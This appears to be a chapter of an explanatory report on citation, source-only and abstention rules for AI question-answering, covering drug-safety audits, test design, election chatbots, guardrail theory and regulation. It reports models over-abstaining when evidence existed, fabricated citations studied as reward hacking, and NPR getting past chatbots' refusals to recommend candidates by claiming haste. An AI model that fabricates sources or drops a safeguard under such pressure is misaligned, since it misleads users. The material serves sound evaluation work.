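In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely various drugs are to injure the liver. The evidence is scattered across case reports, product labels and databases. For a new drug, a lack of reports may mean only that few people have taken it, so a model that treats missing evidence as a sign of safety can give false reassurance.

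The test covered 47 drugs. Public databases link 12 of them to liver injury and classify 10 as controls without that link. The other 25 are recent or little known. Each of the five models answered three times per drug in each of two modes, for a total of 1,410 responses.

In the closed-book mode, the prompt contained only the drug's name and a risk scale from 0 to 100, where 25 means rare or weakly suspected injury and 75 means known, clinically meaningful injury. The models also gave a risk category and their confidence, and could abstain.

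For the other mode, software searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for titles and abstracts about each drug. It sorted the records by whether they gave direct evidence of liver injury and removed any that mentioned the databases used for scoring, so the models couldn't copy the expected answer. The prompt contained the remaining records and stated how many were direct evidence. The models could use and cite only those records. If none were direct evidence, the models had to abstain or give an uncertain response, without treating the lack of evidence as a sign of low risk. Shi and colleagues call this protocol "evidence-gated", although nothing outside the model blocks an answer.

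The supplied records contained direct evidence for 9 drugs and none for the other 38.

| Model | Abstained without direct evidence, closed-book | Abstained without direct evidence, protocol | Drugs falsely reassured about, closed-book | Drugs falsely reassured about, protocol | Definite answers where evidence existed, protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 100% | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 88.9% |
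| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 100% | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 100% | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 100% | 12 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 25.9% |

The false-reassurance columns count the drugs linked to liver injury that a model rated as low risk (a score of 25 or less), with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100, in at least one of three attempts.

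The protocol also eliminated false high-risk ratings. In closed-book mode, DeepSeek rated two of the 10 control drugs as high risk and Qwen rated one. Under the protocol, no model did, but each abstained in 21 of its 30 responses about those drugs.

### Obedience and judgment

The models abstained in all 570 responses about drugs without direct evidence. Shi and colleagues describe this as adherence to the protocol rather than self-restraint. The software had already identified which drugs lacked evidence, so a line of code that returned a fixed refusal whenever the evidence count was zero would also have scored 100%.

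Much of the fall in false reassurance has the same explanation. Eight of the 12 drugs linked to liver injury had no direct evidence in the supplied records, so the prompt ruled out a low-risk answer for them. The other four drugs are a better test because the models had to interpret the evidence themselves. Four models gave no confident reassurance about any of these drugs. Qwen did for one, which was the only false reassurance that remained under the protocol.

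Every PubMed identifier that the models cited was in the supplied set, which rules out invented references but doesn't show that the abstracts support the claims. The models' descriptions of how strong the evidence was matched the supplied labels in 91% to 100% of responses with citations, though a model could achieve this by copying the labels.

Under the protocol, Gemini included a citation in 24% of its responses and Qwen in 85% (120 of 141). Only 27 of Qwen's 141 responses concerned drugs with direct evidence, so at least 93 of the 120 with citations were abstentions. The perfect citation score therefore comes largely from responses that made no risk assessment.

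### What the protocol cost

Under the protocol, a model could assess only 9 of the 47 drugs (19%). The researchers deliberately chose difficult drugs, so coverage might be higher for the drugs that pharmacists usually ask about. A better search would also have raised coverage. When Shi and colleagues searched PubMed again, they found direct evidence for five more drugs. The original search had found such evidence for 9 of these 14 drugs and retrieved only 13 of the 31 relevant records.

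At least 5 of the 38 drugs on which the models abstained therefore had evidence that the search had missed. No model abstained on a drug it should have assessed from the supplied records, but every model did so for 5 of 14 drugs (36%) when measured against the PubMed abstracts. The true rate may be higher, because the second search didn't cover product labels or the full text of papers.

Four of the five missed drugs were among the 12 linked to liver injury, so it would be false to tell a pharmacist that "there is no evidence" about any of those four.

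The fifth was primaquine, one of the control drugs, so the list of safe drugs used to score the models was evidently not entirely reliable either.

Some models also hesitated when they had evidence. None formally abstained, but Qwen chose a definite risk category in only 7 of 27 responses and answered "uncertain" in the other 20. It had been the most willing to answer from memory, abstaining on only 5.3% of drugs without direct evidence, so its closed-book behaviour didn't predict how it would respond to strict rules. Whether Qwen's 20 "uncertain" responses count as over-abstention depends on how a tester treats hedged answers. Some of the evidence was ambiguous, but the other four models chose a definite category in at least 24 of 27 responses.

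Restricting a model to a few reports may also lead it to overstate a risk. Given direct evidence, both GPT-5.5 and Gemini rated cetirizine, a common hay fever drug, as high risk. Shi and colleagues don't count this as an error, because their reference databases link cetirizine to liver injury. But case reports describe patients who were harmed and don't show how many others took the drug safely, so a model that relies on them alone can't judge how common the harm is.

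### Where the expert reviewers disagreed

The 12 drugs linked to liver injury also include metformin, a standard diabetes treatment, and losartan, a blood-pressure drug. A link in a database can mean injury is possible but rare, and the prompt's scale gave rare injury a score of 25. A low-risk rating could therefore count as false reassurance and still be medically reasonable.

Two experts independently reviewed 24 of the closed-book responses that rated a drug as low risk. One found all 24 ratings reasonable and none of the responses too reassuring. The other found 22 ratings reasonable and three responses too reassuring. One of those three put aliskiren, a blood-pressure drug, in an acceptable category but gave it a score of zero with high confidence. The other two rated bupivacaine, a local anaesthetic, as low risk, but the reviewer preferred a moderate rating because of rare reports of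 liver injury and thought the model should have abstained.

This disagreement affects whether the protocol is worth using. By the stricter reviewer's count, withholding all 24 responses would prevent 3 bad ones and lose 21 good ones. If abstaining does no harm itself, that is worthwhile only when a bad response does more than 7 times as much harm as a good one does good. If each abstention also does as much harm as a good response does good, the threshold rises to 15 times. Many hospitals would put the harm of false reassurance about a drug higher than that. By the other reviewer's count, withholding the responses would prevent no harm. The researchers picked the 24 to cover different kinds of response, so the true ratio of good to bad responses could be quite different.

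The reviewers disagreed even more about excessive warnings. Of six responses that rated a drug as high risk or seemed to overstate the danger, one reviewer found one inappropriate and the other found all six so. Both approved all 15 abstentions they saw, but they weren't allowed to search the web, so they couldn't check whether the PubMed search had missed something.

### Taking the prompt apart

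The two modes differ in at least four ways. The protocol adds documents, limits the model to them, restricts what it can cite and tells it to abstain. To find out which parts mattered, Shi and colleagues ran an ablation on DeepSeek and Qwen, removing or changing one part at a time.

The first change kept the closed-book mode and strengthened its warnings about uncertainty. The models then abstained more often but still gave some low-risk ratings to drugs linked to liver injury. An organisation that can't supply documents therefore shouldn't expect stronger warnings to prevent such ratings.

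Next they supplied the PubMed records without the labels that marked direct evidence. When direct evidence was missing, the models still abstained much more often than in the closed-book mode. This is the audit's best sign that they can identify inadequate evidence without labels. Removing only the count of direct records from the full prompt made little difference, so the models weren't abstaining simply because the count was zero.

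In a separate test, the researchers added the reference databases' classifications to the supplied records for 32 drugs. Both models stopped abstaining entirely, so they hadn't simply been refusing regardless of the evidence. DeepSeek rated every drug linked to liver injury as a moderate or high risk. Qwen did so in only 26% of its responses, even though the records it had been told to rely on now included the classifications. Missing evidence was evidently not the only reason for Qwen's caution under the protocol.

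None of these versions kept the documents while removing only the citation requirement or only the instruction to abstain. The ablation shows that supplying relevant text matters, but not how much each of the three rules contributes to the remaining effect.

### Experiments that vary the rules

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, come closer to testing whether a model can detect missing evidence. They used a collection of 331 questions and answers about Singapore government policies, on subjects such as immigration and pensions. For each question, they removed its answer from the collection and gave GPT-4o the five most similar entries that remained. The model should have abstained every time, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer was missing.

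GPT-4o abstained on 40% of the questions when the prompt asked for a citation and told it to write "no citation" if no entry was relevant. With a stricter prompt that kept the citation requirement and added a source-only rule and an instruction to say "I don't know", abstention rose to 61%. When GPT-4o received the whole remaining collection instead of five entries, abstention rose from 27% to 49%.

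The two added rules therefore raised abstention by about 20 percentage points, but it's unclear from the experiment which rule caused the increase. Even with both rules, GPT-4o still answered 39% of the questions. In the liver audit, by contrast, no model answered when the prompt stated that direct evidence was missing. GPT-4o is older than the models in that audit, which may explain part of the gap, but it also had the harder task of working out for itself that evidence was missing.

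About a third of the answers GPT-4o gave under the stricter prompt were at least mostly correct. For every 100 questions, the added rules prevented about 16 wrong answers and 5 acceptable ones. The supplied entries supported none of these answers.

The test contains no answerable questions, so it can't detect whether a model declines questions it should answer. The model that judged the replies also counted "no citation" as an abstention, which makes it hard to separate the effect of requiring citations from the effect of allowing abstention.

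In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) varied the instructions on citation and abstention in separate prompts. He gave 12 versions of open models 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, but no documents. A third of the questions had no genuine source to cite. Nine versions had been through post-training, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

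With a plain prompt, about 34% of the responses from those nine contained at least one fabricated citation. Asking for at least two citations raised this to 74%, or 57% by a more conservative count. Longer answers have room for more references, so Naboulsi also tested a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The rate for that prompt was 45%, so length explains only part of the increase.

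Another prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all 12 versions, the share of responses containing any citation fell from 68% with the plain prompt to 32%. At most 32% of responses could therefore have contained a fabricated citation, compared with about 52% when the prompt asked for citations. However, the prompt may not have made the rest of each answer any more accurate.

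The experiment never combined the citation requirement with permission to decline. A prompt with both might keep most of the benefit of the permission, or the requirement might override it. Naboulsi also couldn't test source-only answering, because the experiment didn't include documents.

In *LegalCiteBench* (2026), the effect of an abstention rule again depended heavily on the model. The paper compared responses to legal citation tasks with and without the rule, using 19,596 pairs of responses for each model. Some models gave fewer misleading answers with the rule, but Mistral-7B abstained on only 1.7% of tasks even with it. Where the rule helped, it made models less likely to invent a legal authority but no better at naming the right one.

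### A test that would separate the rules

A factorial test of the three rules would turn each one on or off in every combination, giving eight prompts. Every model would answer the same questions from the same documents under each prompt. Hintsanen used a small version of this design, testing an instruction alone, a gate alone, both and neither.

The table gives invented results for 100 questions whose answers are missing from the documents and 100 that the documents do answer.

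| Rules in the prompt | Answered without evidence | Declined although answerable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1 |
| Source-only | 35 | 4 |
| Citation | 55 | 1 |
| Abstention | 25 | 6 |
| Source-only and citation | 32 | 5 |
| Source-only and abstention | 10 | 9 |
| Citation and abstention | 24 | 6 |
| All three | 9 | 10 |

Together, the three rules prevented 51 unsupported answers and caused 9 needless refusals. The citation requirement contributed almost nothing to this result, since dropping it from the complete set raises unsupported answers only from 9 to 10. A study that compared only the top and bottom rows of the table would have missed this.

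The table also shows that the rules overlap. Source-only answering prevents 25 unsupported answers when added to a prompt with no rules (60 − 35), but only 15 when the prompt already has the abstention rule (25 − 10). Statisticians call this difference of 10 an interaction. It arises here because both rules prevent some of the same answers, so adding their separate effects would overstate their combined effect.

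A test of the three rules should vary the documents as well as the rules. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* provides suitable conditions, with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages for the same questions. Whether the prompt includes a notice that evidence is missing should be a separate factor, so that the test measures both obedience to the notice and judgment without it. A closed-book condition for each model, as Vollmer and colleagues used, would show the documents' effect before any rule applies.

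It is hard to word each rule so that it can be tested alone. "Use only these documents" implies that the model should decline when they contain no answer, and "write 'no citation' if nothing is relevant" comes close to an abstention rule. Researchers would need several wordings of each rule to check that a result doesn't depend on one phrase, and a length control like Naboulsi's would also help. The scoring should record truth, support and citation separately.

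Testing all three rules together is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsupported answers from 15% to 10%, researchers need about 680 responses with a rule and 680 without it. A factorial test uses the same responses to test all three rules, so 170 questions, each asked under eight prompts, are enough for one model and one kind of evidence. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many responses. Researchers can also test a gate without generating new answers by applying it to the saved ones, provided they recorded the signals it uses.

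## How are the rules assigned, enforced and tested in a working system?

An organisation should assign rules by type of question, because the same assistant can receive both harmless and risky questions. Code can enforce some rules, such as limits on which documents the system searches, but others are instructions that the model may not follow. Only testing shows how often the model follows them, and it takes hundreds of test questions to show that failures are rare.

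### Assigning the rules

Take an invented county election office that wants an assistant on its website. It could proceed in six steps:

1. Sort the questions by risk. Old emails and call records show what people ask. For each kind of question, staff write down what happens if the answer is wrong, who would notice, and whether anyone could put it right in time. A wrong opening time wastes a trip, but a wrong registration deadline can cost someone their vote.
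2. Pick a model profile. The office runs several models on its own questions and documents, counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and compares the models using its estimate of what an error costs.
3. Choose the rules. A question about opening hours needs only a link to the right page. For deadlines, the office applies all three rules and shows no answer unless the search has found a current official page. The assistant never recommends a candidate, whatever the documents contain.
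4. Define the fallback. If the assistant can't answer a question about deadlines, it links to the official calendar and gives a phone number. The number helps only if somebody answers it.
5. Test the whole system, including the search and the fallback, on questions that nobody used to build it.
6. Monitor it after launch, and give a named person the authority to switch it off.

The assistant also has to classify each question correctly. Suppose strict rules apply to questions about deadlines and loose rules to general enquiries, and the sorting software misclassifies five of 100 deadline questions as general enquiries. If the strict rules let through an error on 1% of questions and the loose rules on 10%, the 95 correctly sorted questions produce about one error and the other five about half an error, or about a third of the total. Applying the strict rules to any unclear question avoids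 most of these extra errors but causes some needless refusals.

The table illustrates how the choices might differ between four tasks. An organisation's own costs and tests could change any of them.

| Task | Model profile | Rules | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Most right answers, even if it guesses | None while drafting | None | The writer reads every word and can check the facts before publication |
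| Internal search | Few unsupported answers, few needless refusals | Source-only answering, links to passages, abstention | Ordinary search results | Staff can open the page, and a refusal costs them a few minutes |
| Public information | Few wrong answers, reliable citations | All three, with a block if the search finds no approved page | Official page and a staffed phone line | The public often can't recognise an error, and a missed deadline may be final |
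| Clinical or legal advice | Fewest wrong answers, even with low coverage | All three, with checked quotations and a gate | A qualified person | An error can do severe and permanent harm |

### What code enforces and what a prompt requests

Each of the three rules has a part that code can enforce and a part that depends on the model.

| Rule | What code can enforce | What remains a request |
|---|---|---|
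| Source-only answering | The search covers only approved documents | The model ignores what it learned in training |
| Citation requirement | Each identifier belongs to a passage that the search returned | The passage supports the claim |
| Abstention | A fixed refusal replaces the answer when the search finds nothing usable | The model declines when passages are on the right topic but don't settle the question |

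A second model can check some of what the prompt requests, but it makes mistakes of its own.

The same product can enforce a rule in code under one setting and rely on the prompt under another. AI Answers, an add-on for the website-building system Drupal, answers visitors' questions from a site's own pages and puts a numbered source after each claim. *How Drupal Grounds AI Answers in a Site's Own Content* (Joseph, 2026) describes an inspection of the add-on's code and a local test with GPT-4o mini. When the search finds no usable source, code can replace the model's reply, but only if the site receives the reply all at once. By default, the answer box streams the reply, showing words as the model writes them, and once words start to appear, a refusal depends on the prompt.

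A developer can avoid part of this problem by checking whether the search found anything before the model starts writing. Checks on the answer itself, such as whether its quotations are genuine, can run only on the finished text, so the user has to wait for it. A few seconds' wait seems worthwhile to get a correct registration deadline. The version Joseph describes was a beta release not covered by Drupal's security advisories.

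Software can also display misleading sources under a correct refusal. The developer paulsheldrake reported that a Drupal search assistant correctly refused to answer "Who is Taylor Swift?" but still listed irrelevant sources. The software had shown sources unless the model wrote a marker to hide them. After the fix, it shows sources only if the model writes a marker to show them. If the model omits the marker, the user now sees no sources instead of misleading ones.

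Taking the risky decision away from the model is safer still. *Generative LLMs for educational recommendation* (Wang, Bekarystankyzy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary code scores practice exercises from a student's record and picks the best ones. The language model only explains the choice, so it can't change which exercise the student gets. The prompt instructs the model to cite labelled evidence and to say when the record contains none, but it may not comply. An election office could likewise have code look up the deadline in a table and insert it into the reply, with the model writing only the words around it.

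*Responsible Retrieval Augmented Generation for Climate Decision Making from Documents* describes a 2024 prototype of a climate-policy assistant. The assistant screens the user's question, searches a single document the user has chosen and writes an answer. Automatic evaluators then check every answer, and the system shows users the results.

One evaluator checks whether answers breach the project's content policy, which requires them to be impartial, faithful to their sources and cautious about risks to people. The developers compared four models in this role on 1,009 labelled answers, 157 of which broke the policy. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

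| Checking model | Breaches caught, of 157 | Good answers flagged, of 852 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 155 | 297 | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 151 | 128 | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 136 | 95 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 | 76 | 13 | 91% |

Llama rarely flagged anything and most answers were good, so it had the highest accuracy even though it missed more than half of the breaches. The developers chose Gemini to catch more breaches, accepting more false alarms. It caught 75 more breaches than Llama and flagged 115 more good answers, so Gemini is the better choice if a missed breach does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it only displays a warning, but much more if it blocks a good answer, so a checker that suits one use may not suit the other.

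### A one-word error

In *Shall be machined*, Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues describe an error that could pass all of these checks. They worked with the Norwegian energy company Equinor to build 60 test cases from the industry's governance documents, which set out how staff must do their work. In one example, a worker on an oil platform asks what they "should" do with forged piston surfaces. The relevant passage reads that such surfaces "shall be machined", but the model's answer is that they "should be machined". Experts must mark this as wrong because in these documents "shall" means an obligation and "should" only a recommendation.

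The answer comes from the right passage and could carry a valid citation, but it uses "should" where the passage uses "shall". Garigliotti and colleagues suspect that the model copied "should" from the question. A worker who reads the answer as advice might skip a mandatory step. Code could flag this substitution, but someone who knows the documents has to tell the developer that it matters. Such a person is also needed for the test questions, since an outsider would probably mark this answer correct.

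The experiment assumes that the search has already found the right passage, so it tests models and prompts rather than a working assistant. A full test would also need to include cases where the search returns the wrong procedure or an old version.

### Chatbots and the US midterms

Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots on voters' questions before the US midterm elections in November 2026. McQue (2026) reported the results for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going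 to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic replied that part of the research used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them similar. Whoever is right about Claude, an organisation that builds on a developer interface can't assume it includes the public chatbot's safeguards, so it has to test the configuration its own users will get.

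Questions about voting are risky for a model that answers from memory. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states, counties and precincts, and change with every election. A model may have learned last year's deadline or a neighbouring state's. The published results don't show which rules each chatbot followed, so we can't tell from them how much a source-only rule would have helped.

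A separate test by the research organisation ISD found a rate about twice as high. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29% of responses to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of those were incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate and outdated responses made up 12% of all responses, close to the other test's 13.9%. The two tests used different questions, but much of the gap probably comes from whether an incomplete answer counts as a failure. For voters it sometimes should, because an accurate list of accepted identity documents is little use if it omits the only one they have.

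NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates to three invented New York voters (a liberal, a conservative and an independent). All five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, four of the five listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative. Gemini declined every time. OpenAI objected that the test set out to provoke a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts.

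OpenAI's objection is reasonable about how often voters see such lists, but a rule that fails when the user is in a hurry will also fail for real users, many of whom are in a hurry. If testers had asked each question only once, they would have recorded five successful refusals here. They should therefore follow each refusal with what people ordinarily say next, such as that they have no time or only want a rough idea.

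### Whether readers supply the last check

Citations make checking possible, but many readers don't check consistently. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI systems at least once a month. Nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did. They most often checked by looking for more information online or reviewing the sources the chatbot gave. About 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompted them to check. These habits are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they check.

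In an experiment with 5,151 people, each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about snake plant care, a simple physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some replies were wrong. The wrong reply about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots also showed source icons or a confidence rating.

On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct replies 3.78 on average and wrong replies 3.63. A randomly chosen person who saw a correct reply would give a higher rating than one who saw a wrong reply only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

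Marking a reply as high confidence rather than low confidence raised people's accuracy ratings about as much as the reply being correct did. The average rating was 3.77 for replies marked high confidence and 3.62 for those marked low confidence, even though the researchers had assigned the marks without regard to whether the reply was correct. Replies with source icons had the highest average rating, 3.79, but the differences between the kinds of indicator were small enough to be due to chance.

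The participants couldn't open the sources in a screenshot, so the experiment measured first impressions, not what people find when they check. A pharmacist who reads the cited passage should do far better. But first impressions influence whether anyone opens the source. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

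An organisation that counts on its users or staff to catch errors should therefore measure how many they catch. In a trial, it can plant known mistakes among the answers and count how many of them people report. In the earlier example, a reviewer who caught four in five errors cut the cost of a wrong answer from 20 to 4. If the trial shows that reviewers catch only three in ten, the cost falls only to 14, and the threshold for answering should stay close to its level without review. Showing the supporting quotation beside each claim may help, since interviewees preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts were easier to check.

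### How many questions a test needs

A test without failures doesn't show that a system never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance of 300 trials in a row without a failure is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. So 300 trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials. After 50 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 6%.

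A test that finds a few failures can still support the same claim if it is longer.

| Failures found | Trials needed to rule out a rate above 1% | Trials needed to rule out a rate above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The tester has to set the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps adding questions until the result looks good enough will eventually get a pass by luck.

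A trial also counts only if the failure could occur in it. A system can miss an abstention only on an unanswerable question, so if 60 of 300 questions are unanswerable, a test with no missed abstentions rules out only a rate above about 5% on such questions. Ten rewordings of one question aren't ten independent trials, because a system that gets one wrong will probably get the others wrong too. They are still worth including if the tester counts them as one question.

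Graders also miss failures. If a grader notices 80% of them, 300 trials with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above about 1.25%. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high. At that rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month would give 100 wrong answers, which is tolerable for questions about opening hours but not for questions about drug doses.

These figures apply only to questions like the ones in the test. An election office that tests its assistant in March with questions about registration learns little about how it will perform in October, when people ask where to vote and whether their postal ballot has arrived.

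### When a perfect guardrail can exist

Testing can show that failures are rare, but a buyer may want a guarantee that they never happen. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves when such a guarantee is possible. The paper defines a guard as a program that reads a prompt and the language model's output, then either blocks the output or passes it. A policy is the set of forbidden outputs, and a perfect guard blocks those outputs and no others.

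Suppose a language model can produce any finite string of characters. Then a perfect guard, one that is never wrong, exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always work out whether an output is forbidden. If there is such an algorithm, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, someone with a perfect guard could decide whether any given text is forbidden by running the model with one prompt and random seed after another until it produced that text, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search would always end because the model can produce any text.

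For an undecidable policy, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could list and correct them, and the corrected guard would be an algorithm that decides the policy. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Code can perfectly enforce a ban on certain phrases, or a rule that every source identifier must appear on a given list, because both are decidable. A ban on all false statements is undecidable, because no algorithm can determine the truth of every statement of arithmetic.

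A perfect guard can still exist in principle for a working system, because real systems limit the length of an answer and so have only finitely many possible outputs. The theorem doesn't show how to build one. It also doesn't set a minimum average error rate, because a guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that users almost never see. Amer and colleagues stress that their result does not show that guardrails are ineffective.

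Their practical advice is to replace "the system must never do this" with a tolerated error rate when the rule depends on meaning or effect. The policy should state the kind of use and the kind of attacker that the rate applies to, and who reviews the mistakes. An average rate says little about deliberate attacks. If attackers make up a share α of uses, get a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ and cause harm of at least λ each time, the expected harm per use is at least

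α × σ × λ

If one use in 1,000 is an attack, one attack in five succeeds, and each success causes a harm of 500, the expected harm is 0.1 per use, even if the guard hardly ever fails for ordinary users.

### Monitoring after launch

Amer and colleagues also point out that a guardrail can do harm by blocking, for example, a warning that somebody needed. Staff should therefore review refusals as well as answers. If the documents could have answered the question, the refusal may be due to a failed search, a missing page or a threshold that is too strict, and each needs a different fix.

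A modest weekly sample will detect a large rise in the error rate. Suppose staff check 100 answers a week and investigate whenever they find three or more errors. If the error rate is 1%, they will investigate needlessly in about 8% of weeks. If it rises to 5%, they have an 88% chance of noticing in the first week. A rise from 1% to 2% would usually go unnoticed for a while, so the kinds of question where errors are most dangerous need larger samples of their own.

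The log for each answer should include the question, the retrieved passages, the reply, the results of any checks, and the versions of the model, prompt and documents. Without the versions, nobody can tell whether a new error came from an updated model or an edited page. The office should also rerun its fixed test after any change to the model, prompt or documents. An election office should do the same when a court ruling moves a deadline, even if the software hasn't changed.

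### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act and the main American guidance focus more on whether an organisation has tested its system and can oversee it than on specific answering rules. Neither prescribes source-only answering, citations or abstention for question-answering systems in general.

Under the AI Act, a chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Much stricter duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some medical devices, systems that help courts research and interpret the law, and systems meant to influence how people vote. A law firm's research tool or an assistant that only gives polling times would not automatically count as high-risk.

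Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must test it against measures and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The organisation that deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The Act originally scheduled most of these duties for August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028, so an organisation needs to confirm which date applies to its system.

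The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as voluntary guidance. NIST uses "confabulation" to mean false content that a model presents confidently. It advises organisations to verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before launch and during monitoring. It also warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests, which is a good reason not to approve an assistant based only on a vendor's demonstration.
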